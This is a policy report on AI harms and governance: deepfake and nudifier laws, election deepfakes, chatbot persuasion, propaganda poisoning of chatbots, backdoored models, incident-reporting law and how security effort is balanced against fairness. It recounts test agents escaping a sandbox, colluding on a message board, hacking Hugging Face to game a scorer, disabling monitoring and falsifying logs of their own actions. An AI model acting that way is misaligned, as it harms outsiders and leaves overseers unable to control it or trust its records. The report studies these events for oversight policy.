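Early enforcement looks weak. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still open to users in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most relied on a tick-box to confirm that the person pictured had consented, whereas a system built for intimate images is expected under the regulation to collect and demonstrate consent reliably. The tenth site, governed by Estonian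 law, appeared to have gone offline, according to *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

Mantzarlis tested the ten sites with an AI-generated picture to avoid undressing a real person. No site rejected the picture for its content, and six produced a nude for free. This does not quite prove a breach, because the ban protects only identifiable people and the person in the picture didn't exist. Mantzarlis therefore suggests a legal safe harbour that would let testers use real photographs donated for the purpose.

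Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but an anonymous operator abroad may never pay one. The week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework to enforce it. The companies that these sites depend on are easier to reach. Mantzarlis found that the sites used services from Cloudflare and Google, and that at least two appeared to run an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta on the ban's first day what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

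In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want to go further by requiring payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check their customers. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and concluded that about one woman member in six was depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Eight women, about 3% of the women members, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Most of the others counted appeared on pages that put a politician's portrait next to a link to a nudification tool, or in search results for pages that may never have held an image. Those pages are evidence of demand, and a duty on search engines could remove many of them.

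### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, mainly deals with images that already exist. It criminalises publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including deepfakes. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image, and copies of it, within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) if a platform misses the deadline, and Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) carries the agency's advice to them. Shultz and colleagues point out that the UK now has a 48-hour limit too, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

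The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites within a day or so of the platform rules taking effect. A warning letter carries no penalty, so the letters show only that the agency was paying attention. To judge the Act, outsiders would need to know how many requests platforms receive, how many they meet on time and how many are false.

Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation worry most about false removal requests. The Act protects platforms when they remove lawful material in good faith, but they risk a penalty if they wrongly leave a reported image up. With 48 hours to decide, a cautious platform will remove nearly everything reported, including news photographs and lawful adult work. The Act has no penalty for dishonest requests and doesn't require platforms to hear from the person who posted the image. Before signing the bill, Donald Trump told Congress that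 he would use it for himself too, which gave critics some support.

The objection is a good reason to amend the Act but not to drop the deadline, because an image can reach an entire school in an afternoon. Congress could let platforms hide a reported image immediately, give the person who posted it a week to object, and penalise knowingly false requests.

Bans on the tools raise a different free-speech problem. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Techdirt disapproved of Grok's images but thought xAI had a good case because the law was broad enough to restrict lawful expression. The EU's ban is less open to this criticism because it covers only realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented.

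### Elections in Slovakia, Romania and the United States

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Both denied it, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. A legally required media silence before the vote made the recording harder to rebut. Progressive Slovakia lost by 18% to 23%, and foreign commentators soon called it the first election swung by a deepfake.

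Nobody has shown that the deepfake recording changed the result of Slovakia's election. Polls had put the parties close together, and no survey measured how many voters heard the recording and changed their minds. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue that the attention to AI obscured older causes, including low trust in institutions and Slovak politicians who spread false claims themselves.

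Deepfakes had little to do with the annulment of Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-digit support in most polls, won the first round in November after a surge on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote two weeks later. Declassified intelligence documents described about 25,000 coordinated accounts and undeclared payments to influencers. Georgescu had reported spending nothing. Rules on campaign funding and fake accounts would have applied whether or not anyone used AI. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, later warned that a court should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone, because the public can't check it.

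In the campaign for the US midterms of 3 November 2026, politicians openly used deepfakes. In October 2025 the Republican Senate campaign committee published an AI-made video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking words he had said in an interview. The next month a Republican candidate in Georgia, Mike Collins, published one in which Senator Jon Ossoff mocked farmers in words Ossoff had never said. The second is plainly worse, but an "AI-generated" label would not distinguish between them. A month after the vote, it is too soon to separate the effect of such videos from that of everything else voters saw, and the Democrats' victory doesn't show whether the videos influenced voters.

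The number of deepfakes is also a poor measure of deception. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 cases from that year's elections around the world and found no deceptive intent in half of them. Some campaigns, for instance, had used AI to translate speeches. The researchers thought most of the deceptive examples would have been cheap to make without AI.

### How well AI persuades

The better evidence for alarm comes from studies of chatbots. Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect measured for campaign adverts in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5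 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The models persuaded mostly by making many factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also increased the share of claims that were false.

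Sceptics reply that the researchers paid people to talk to a political chatbot, which few voters would choose to do. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) took this into account and estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 by ordinary campaigning. But they found ordinary campaigning much easier to expand, because campaigns already know how to put adverts in front of millions of people. Changes in opinion also fade, and in a real campaign the other side responds. Kalla and Broockman's earlier review of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact in American general elections had, on average, no persuasive effect.

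Both readings can be right, because they can apply to different cases. A single fake video released to a divided public probably changes few votes. A popular assistant that slanted its everyday answers could have much more influence, because people already consult it and would not expect its answers to be politically slanted. Undisclosed political instructions in a chatbot are therefore a better target for regulation than satirical videos.

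Broad bans have also done badly in American courts. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated free speech. Narrower rules have worked better. In January 2024 a call in Joe Biden's cloned voice told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind it $6 million under rules on deceptive caller ID, although a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Lies about when or how to vote are easy to define and have little value as speech.

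### The Pravda network

Some propaganda may be meant for chatbots more than for people. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because few people visit the sites, the project suggested that their real audience was AI systems that collect text from the web.

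In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported testing ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim neutrally, with a leading question, and while posing as someone trying to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower figure. The four chatbots tested repeated false claims in 5% of answers and mentioned the network's sites in 8%, often to warn about them. Most of those mentions were in answers to questions about obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite the network when they find no better sources, and that this doesn't prove the network has successfully manipulated them.

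The two audits disagree less than they appear to. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote and included hostile questions, so it measured how chatbots behave under bad conditions. It also sells data to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem. The other audit used only 13 questions, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter the network. Both audits tested chatbots that companies have since replaced.

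Neither audit shows whether the articles changed the models' weights, which would be data poisoning, or whether the chatbots found them through a live search. Search is more likely for claims that appeared after training ended. The remedies differ, because a company can remove a site from its chatbot's search results in a day, but removing the site's influence from a trained model may require retraining. News organisations and public broadcasters can help by publishing corrections in smaller languages, where a chatbot may otherwise find only the propaganda.

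### The liar's dividend

As the public learns that video can be faked, people caught on genuine recordings can more plausibly call them fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, Donald Trump wrote that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at a Detroit rally that thousands of people attended. A year later, he dismissed a video of objects falling from a White House window as probably AI-made, although officials had already indicated that it was real.

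In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno used five experiments with over 15,000 American adults to test whether such denials work. Participants learned of a real scandal, and some then saw the politician involved call the story misinformation. The denial won back some support when participants had only read about the scandal, but it generally failed when they had watched it on video.

That is only partly reassuring, because the experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make a convincing video from a sentence of text, and viewers may trust video less now. Warning campaigns that teach people to doubt everything they see could reduce that trust further. It would be more useful to teach people how to confirm a recording, for example by looking for other footage of the same event or a signed original. Reporters should ask a politician who calls a recording fake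 for evidence, just as they should ask the person who published it.

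## Reporting attacks and repairing compromised systems

A poisoned model is harder to repair than ordinary software, where programmers can usually find the flaw in the code, correct it and send out an update. The planted behaviour is spread across the model's weights and mixed in with everything else it learned, so there is no faulty line to correct, and the known removal methods may leave part of the behaviour behind. The logs may not show the cause either, because they record what the housing assistant did but not why.

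The fault also spreads to every product built on the model, and sometimes to the output of those products. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent with a backdoor that its developer discovers after nine months. Nobody can tell which of the code the agent wrote in that time is safe, so companies and government agencies have to rewrite it. The scenario is extreme, but a smaller version could happen at the housing office, which would have decided about 75,000 cases in nine months.

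### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet access, and turned off some of the safeguards its public products have. The models escaped through a service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July, without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and took login credentials, private code and some data.

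OpenAI let two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and joined to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

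These findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but they don't show whether OpenAI was careless. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed, and none covered OpenAI's safeguards or its internal investigation. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said it had removed nothing important beyond what the report noted. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also acknowledged that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when it made some of its editing decisions.

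The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report. The Record reported the two companies' public disclosures.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, and the on-call team advises that it needn't stop |
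| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the software service and resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
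| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, when OpenAI added only seven bullet points to its earlier statement, according to Fortune (2026).

### Containing and repairing the damage

OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times before the break-in, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. An organisation therefore needs one place where staff can report odd behaviour, even if they aren't sure it is a security problem. At the housing office, such behaviour could include blocked emails, a sudden rise in top-priority recommendations, or an assistant that opens files a case doesn't require.

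The next step is to cut the system's permissions, which is quicker and less disruptive than turning it off. The office should be able to stop the assistant sending email within minutes, without waiting for the provider, and let it keep drafting letters if that seems safe. Someone needs the authority to do this at night and at weekends. OpenAI is now defining who may halt a test, and is working on a system that ends tests automatically if the staff it alerts don't respond.

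Before anyone repairs the assistant, the office should save the exact model version, the system prompt, the letter, the retrieved records, the tool requests and any memory the agent kept. A model can respond differently to the same input, so investigators may not be able to reproduce the incident even with all of these. The agent must not be able to change this saved evidence. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, agents had faked part of the record of their own actions. The fakes METR found were small trials, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

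The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. If the office kept them for only six months and learned of a backdoor after nine, the first three months of logs would be gone. Keeping logs longer also means keeping applicants' medical letters longer, so the office should restrict access to the logs.

Going back to an earlier version of a model works if a recent update introduced the fault. If the pre-training data was poisoned, every version may have the fault. Repairing the surrounding software may not be enough either. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet. The model behind most of the attack had been trained while the earlier loopholes were open, which may have taught it to look for new ones.

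That leaves retraining the model or withdrawing it. OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. But on 29 July, nine days after linking the model to the attack, it found another version from the same family still running. Tracing a public model through thousands of other companies' products would be much harder. The housing office can't retrain a model, so it would have to switch to another or draft letters by hand. Its contract should require a fallback that the office and the provider have tested.

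The office also has to deal with decisions the assistant has already influenced. Reviewing 75,000 cases at 15 minutes each would take 18,750 hours, or about 11 years' work for one person. If the backdoor only raised households' priority, the office could start with those that received top priority. If these were 3% of the total, one person could check them in about four months.

### Which incidents the law requires someone to report

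Reporting laws differ in what triggers a report, how soon it is due and who receives it:

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Who tells whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | The provider tells the national market surveillance authority |
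| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | A malicious actor exploits a vulnerability in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | Early warning in 24 hours, details in 72 | The manufacturer tells a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| California's SB 53 | Stolen or altered weights, or loss of control, cause death or injury; a catastrophic risk causes harm; or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer of a frontier model tells the state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency |
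| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours | A large developer tells an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| GDPR | A breach of personal data that is likely to put people at risk | 72 hours | The organisation responsible for the data tells the data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, even to products sold before then. Article 73 of the AI Act will have little effect on the housing assistant until the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027.

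Suppose a hidden instruction makes the assistant email 40 households' files to a stranger. The city would have to report the leak under the GDPR within 72 hours. From December 2027, the provider would probably also have to report it under the AI Act, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The Cyber Resilience Act would apply if the assistant was installed software, but probably not if it was only a website. Neither American law would apply, because nobody was injured and the provider didn't develop a frontier model.

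If the software had blocked the email, nobody would normally have to report anything, although the Cyber Resilience Act lets companies report near misses voluntarily. The lack of a duty to report is a serious gap, because the same attack could succeed at another office whose software lacks the block. Requiring a report for each blocked email would overwhelm the regulator, but providers could send regular totals and promptly report any new method of attack. Aviation has a useful precedent in NASA's confidential reporting system, which has let American pilots report near misses since 1976. Reporting usually protects them from penalties for unintentional violations.

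A suspected backdoor that has done no known harm isn't a serious incident under Article 73 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a report of an exploited flaw only when there is reliable evidence of the exploitation, although a break-in at the company that trained the model might be reportable as a severe incident. SB 53 covers altered weights only if they lead to death or injury. Article 20 of the AI Act fits best. When the provider of a high-risk system has "reason to consider" that the system breaks the rules, it will have to correct, disable or withdraw the system and tell deployers. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider will also have to tell the authorities.

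A duty to report suspicions would produce many false alarms, since scanners flag far more clean models than backdoored ones. It could also discourage companies from looking for backdoors. Confidential early warnings to the regulator and to deployers would limit the damage to a company whose model turned out to be clean.

### When nobody ordered the attack

Hugging Face had the same duties to its users whoever attacked it, but OpenAI's duties were much less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in, because the law covers only injuries and catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

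California's law is less definite than that. Its clause on deceptive models requires no injury and exempts only tests designed to bring out the deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and some agents falsified their records. However, METR found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people, and California would also have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI would therefore have had a reasonable case for not reporting. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models comes closer to requiring a report, because signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. But it is unclear how far the code covers a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

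Other rules depend on whether a person meant to do harm. Computer-crime laws generally require intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws exploited by a "malicious actor", and a manufacturer could argue that an agent acting without instructions isn't one. Legislators could avoid this problem by covering any exploitation the system's owner did not permit.

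California relied on older and broader laws when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleged that the company had knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and had misled the public about safety. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

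According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested these claims yet. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta also called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The events of May and June support that argument, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

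The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so even 1,000 violations would cost them only $5 million in total. Court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits could matter much more. But a lawsuit may take years, and the judge would have no detailed law to apply when deciding which safeguards an AI laboratory needs.

A better rule would require a report whenever an agent gets past its limits without permission, whether or not anyone directed it or was hurt. The trigger matters more than the deadline, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later, which would have met even a 72-hour deadline. If the duty to report had begun with the unauthorised internet access in May, a regulator would have heard about it more than six weeks before the break-in.

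The developer should also pay for damage to outsiders, even if they can't prove negligence, because it chose to run the test and they had no say in it. This rule might discourage developers from testing for dangerous abilities, which would be a loss. Limiting it to harm outside the company would leave them free to run well-isolated tests. The Decoder reports that METR wants deeper investigations of the most serious incidents, ideally by independent researchers. A law could let those investigators decide what to examine, whereas METR had to agree its questions with OpenAI.

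### Flaws that outside researchers find

Researchers often find flaws before attackers do. The security industry gives each publicly known flaw a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can tell which product has it and whether a repair exists. The flaw used in EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, is listed as CVE-2025-32711.

A sensible test for whether a prompt injection belongs in the CVE catalogue is whether it gave the attacker something that the system's permissions should have denied. EchoLeak meets this test because it could send private files to a stranger, and Microsoft could repair the product. An entry for a model that sometimes obeys text in a document would apply to every language model and lead to no repair. CVE entries work less well for a backdoor in a base model, because a deployer who looks up its own product may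 find nothing. Entries for models would need to link to the products that contain them.

Many companies pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Google offered up to $20,000, before bonuses, for attacks that made its AI products leak data or take harmful actions, but excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 that year for jailbreaks that worked across many forbidden subjects. Some prompt injections work only once in 20 tries, so researchers should report how many attempts they made, and companies shouldn't dismiss a report because their first attempt to reproduce the attack fails.

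Researchers who test AI systems without an invitation can lose their accounts or face legal threats. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind companies or state prosecutors, and the department can change it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

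The risk is that criminals will claim to be researchers, as the attackers in Anthropic's 2025 cases did. A 2025 Portuguese law addresses this by protecting researchers only if they report a flaw immediately, do no more than they need to find it, seek no profit beyond their normal pay and, soon after the repair, delete any data they obtained. A law for AI could copy these conditions and also protect people who test for hidden loyalties or bias, since computer-security rules may not cover such tests.

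### Sharing warnings

Banks and electricity companies run information sharing and analysis centres, where members report attacks and receive warnings about attacks on others. Banerjee and Aarne propose a similar centre for AI, set up through the US Department of Homeland Security, in which developers and national security agencies would exchange intelligence on threats. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for one.

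In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials and Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server, but the companies did not compare these clues until 20 July. A centre that received technical traces from both might have matched them sooner. But a centre limited to leading developers and security agencies would leave out deployers such as the housing office, which need at least a short warning and advice on which permissions to cut.

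Companies may share less if regulators can use the information against them. California's complaint, for example, cites OpenAI's published findings that agents had disabled monitoring. Promising companies that nobody will use their reports against them would encourage candour, but could also shield careless ones. Mandatory reporting partly avoids this problem, because companies can't lawfully stay silent to protect themselves.

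The signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, control incidents and "precursor signals" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Precursor signals could include the near misses that current laws leave out. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including the United Kingdom, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

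The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration is too weak. That criticism is fair on incident reporting, because the declaration sets no deadline and doesn't specify who would receive the reports, and the governments promise only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. They make a firmer commitment on whistleblowing, which is to offer secure channels where employees can raise concerns without retaliation. Each government could start by naming one office to receive both those concerns and companies' reports of near misses.

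## Dividing effort between security and ethical use

Attack tests, incident reports and tighter permissions take money and staff time that a public office could use for the ethical use of AI instead. Governing ethical use means making sure that a system treats people fairly, and that they can find out how it affects them and challenge the result. The case for putting about as much effort into protecting systems from attack is reasonable, but weaker than its supporters tend to think.

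### The case for equal effort

The argument starts from the fact that ethical rules constrain only people who follow them. A law against discrimination can change how the housing office treats single parents, but it won't stop an intruder from rewriting the assistant's priority rules. A safeguard such as blocking unapproved emails also works against people who ignore the law.

That is true of attackers, but security law doesn't bind them either. It binds providers and deployers, who may neglect security just as they neglect fairness. Most organisations that treat people unfairly don't set out to defy the law. If a regulator orders the housing office to stop refusing too many single parents, the office will probably comply, so an ethical rule reaches the people responsible for that kind of harm.

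Supporters of equal effort also point out that a system stops being fair and transparent once an attacker manipulates it. The office could spend a year removing bias from its assistant, and a backdoor could still make it reject every applicant with a certain surname. The office's records might not reveal the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker who acts through a trusted agent leaves logs that look legitimate.

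This is the best part of the argument, and it shows that fairness depends on security. But a secure assistant can still be unfair. If the office trained it on biased decisions, good security would preserve the bias. An attack may also never happen, whereas a biased assistant harms people every working day.

The remaining premise, that one flaw in a widely used model reaches many people at once, also applies to bias. *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes an experiment in which the company Coefficient Systems had nine language models rank CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. The researchers found racial and gender bias, and its direction depended on the job. One model tended to favour women for a human resources post and men for a software engineering post. Every employer that used that model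 to sort CVs could get the same bias without any attacker involved.

Wide use is therefore a reason to check shared models carefully for every kind of flaw. Attacks differ from accidental failures because the attacker can choose when they happen and whom they harm.

### Harm without an attacker

Some of the worst documented harm came from systems that did what their owners set them up to do, so better protection against hackers would not have prevented it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automated arithmetic rather than AI, unlawfully demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and its risk-scoring model counted foreign nationality as a warning sign.

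The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights gives more recent examples in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee heard of systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and of others that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. All four projects in the Fairness Innovation Challenge, each in a quite different field, found some bias in the systems they examined, though four projects that set out to look for bias can't show how common it is. One of these systems, a hospital model for predicting cardiac arrest, did worse for patients with short medical records, including younger people and emergency admissions.

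Incident databases seem to support putting more effort into security, but they may undercount bias. Huwyler's count included 81 cases of misuse, while bias was one of six categories that shared only nine, so misuse outnumbered bias by at least nine to one. Unlike a deepfake's victim, who can see the deepfake, an applicant who is refused a flat can't see how the office treated other applicants. Finding bias requires comparing results across groups, and DSIT says organisations struggle to get the demographic data they need for this.

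Suppose three of the nine incidents were cases of bias. Misuse would then outnumber bias by 27 to one in the database, but the two would be equally common if an act of misuse were 27 times as likely to be reported. Nobody knows how the reporting rates compare, and 27 is not an absurd guess. The database also counts events rather than people, so the whole Dutch scandal and a scam with one victim could each be one entry.

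Much of the recorded misuse also consists of attacks made with AI, so it is of little help in deciding how much a city should spend on securing its own assistant. Some cases fit both categories, such as the Grok scandal, in which users abused a tool that its owner had chosen to offer with weak safeguards. The counts are useful for finding examples, but not for deciding how to divide a budget.

### The renamed institutes

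Critics of security-led policy worry that institutions that used to deal with fairness will shift their focus to security. The British and American safety institutes are the main test of whether this happens.

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

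In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said that AI's abilities in the areas most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and he announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, because the department was dealing with those through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (checking that systems are safe and responsible to use).

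Dividing the work this way is sensible in principle, because people who can test whether a model helps to make a weapon aren't necessarily the right people to audit a benefits system. But critics doubted that anyone would do the ethical work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with the harms its own institute was dropping, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

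Later events have considerably strengthened the critics' case. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, the only fairness scheme that Kyle named, ended the next month after awarding a little over £465,000 in total. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, about 140 times as much. The comparison is rough, because testing the most advanced models is expensive and the equality and data protection regulators also work on bias, but the gap is still very large.

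The renaming probably reflected a change of priorities that had already begun. In January 2025 the government had split up its data-ethics team, founded in 2018, and moved its staff and work into units responsible for digital services, AI opportunities and digital inclusion. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) explains that this would put specialists closer to the work of driving adoption.

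A year later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) that regulators mostly check AI's compliance with existing law after its release, whereas the AI Security Institute examines leading models before release. Some rules do apply earlier, such as the conditions organisations must meet before they automate certain decisions. But a Black applicant whom a model treats unfairly will usually have to rely on a remedy afterwards.

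In September 2026 the committee concluded that the government had taken important steps on national security but that legal protection of rights was "patchy and confused". It called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government made no commitments by the two-month deadline for its response, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

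In Britain, AI security gets more money than ethical use but has little more legislation behind it. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation to see new models. The committee wants a framework of digital rights alongside new security duties, so it evidently thinks Parliament can pursue both security and ethical use.

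The American change went further. In March 2025 NIST removed "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from the skills it expected of the US AI Safety Institute's research partners and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST also dropped work on labelling AI-made content and tracking its origin. That work helps to counter deepfakes, so the United States was cutting some security research along with fairness research.

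On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security and would no longer limit innovators. CAISI's tasks include testing for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, and looking for backdoors in foreign models, but the statement does not mention discrimination.

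Carvao (2025), in an opinion article listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports the opposite view, that the institute's core mission continued. Both views have proved partly right. Testing continued, and in May 2026 CAISI gained new agreements to evaluate companies' models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But fairness has not regained its earlier priority. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its general guide to AI risk, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which now carries a notice that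 a revision is in progress.

### One set of requirements in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to check its data for bias and to make the system resist attacks. Both duties belong to the same risk management process, and the provider must meet both before selling the system. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), observes that the Act treats risks to fundamental rights on a par with risks to safety.

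The two duties have equal status, but that doesn't settle how a provider should divide its budget. Teichmann points out that the Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable bias or loss of privacy, and leaves much of that judgement to developers, standards bodies and regulators. A provider could do thorough work on attacks and the bare minimum on bias, or the reverse, and an inspector would have no numerical limit to enforce. When the EU postponed the rules for systems like the housing assistant to December 2027, it delayed applicants' protection against both bias and attacks.

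The amending regulation did make it easier to look for bias. The Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The European Union has extended this permission to deployers and to the makers of other systems, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. It did so partly because biased tools for assessing applications can keep certain groups from public services. The housing office could therefore check its own assistant for bias without waiting for the provider.

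### A break-even calculation

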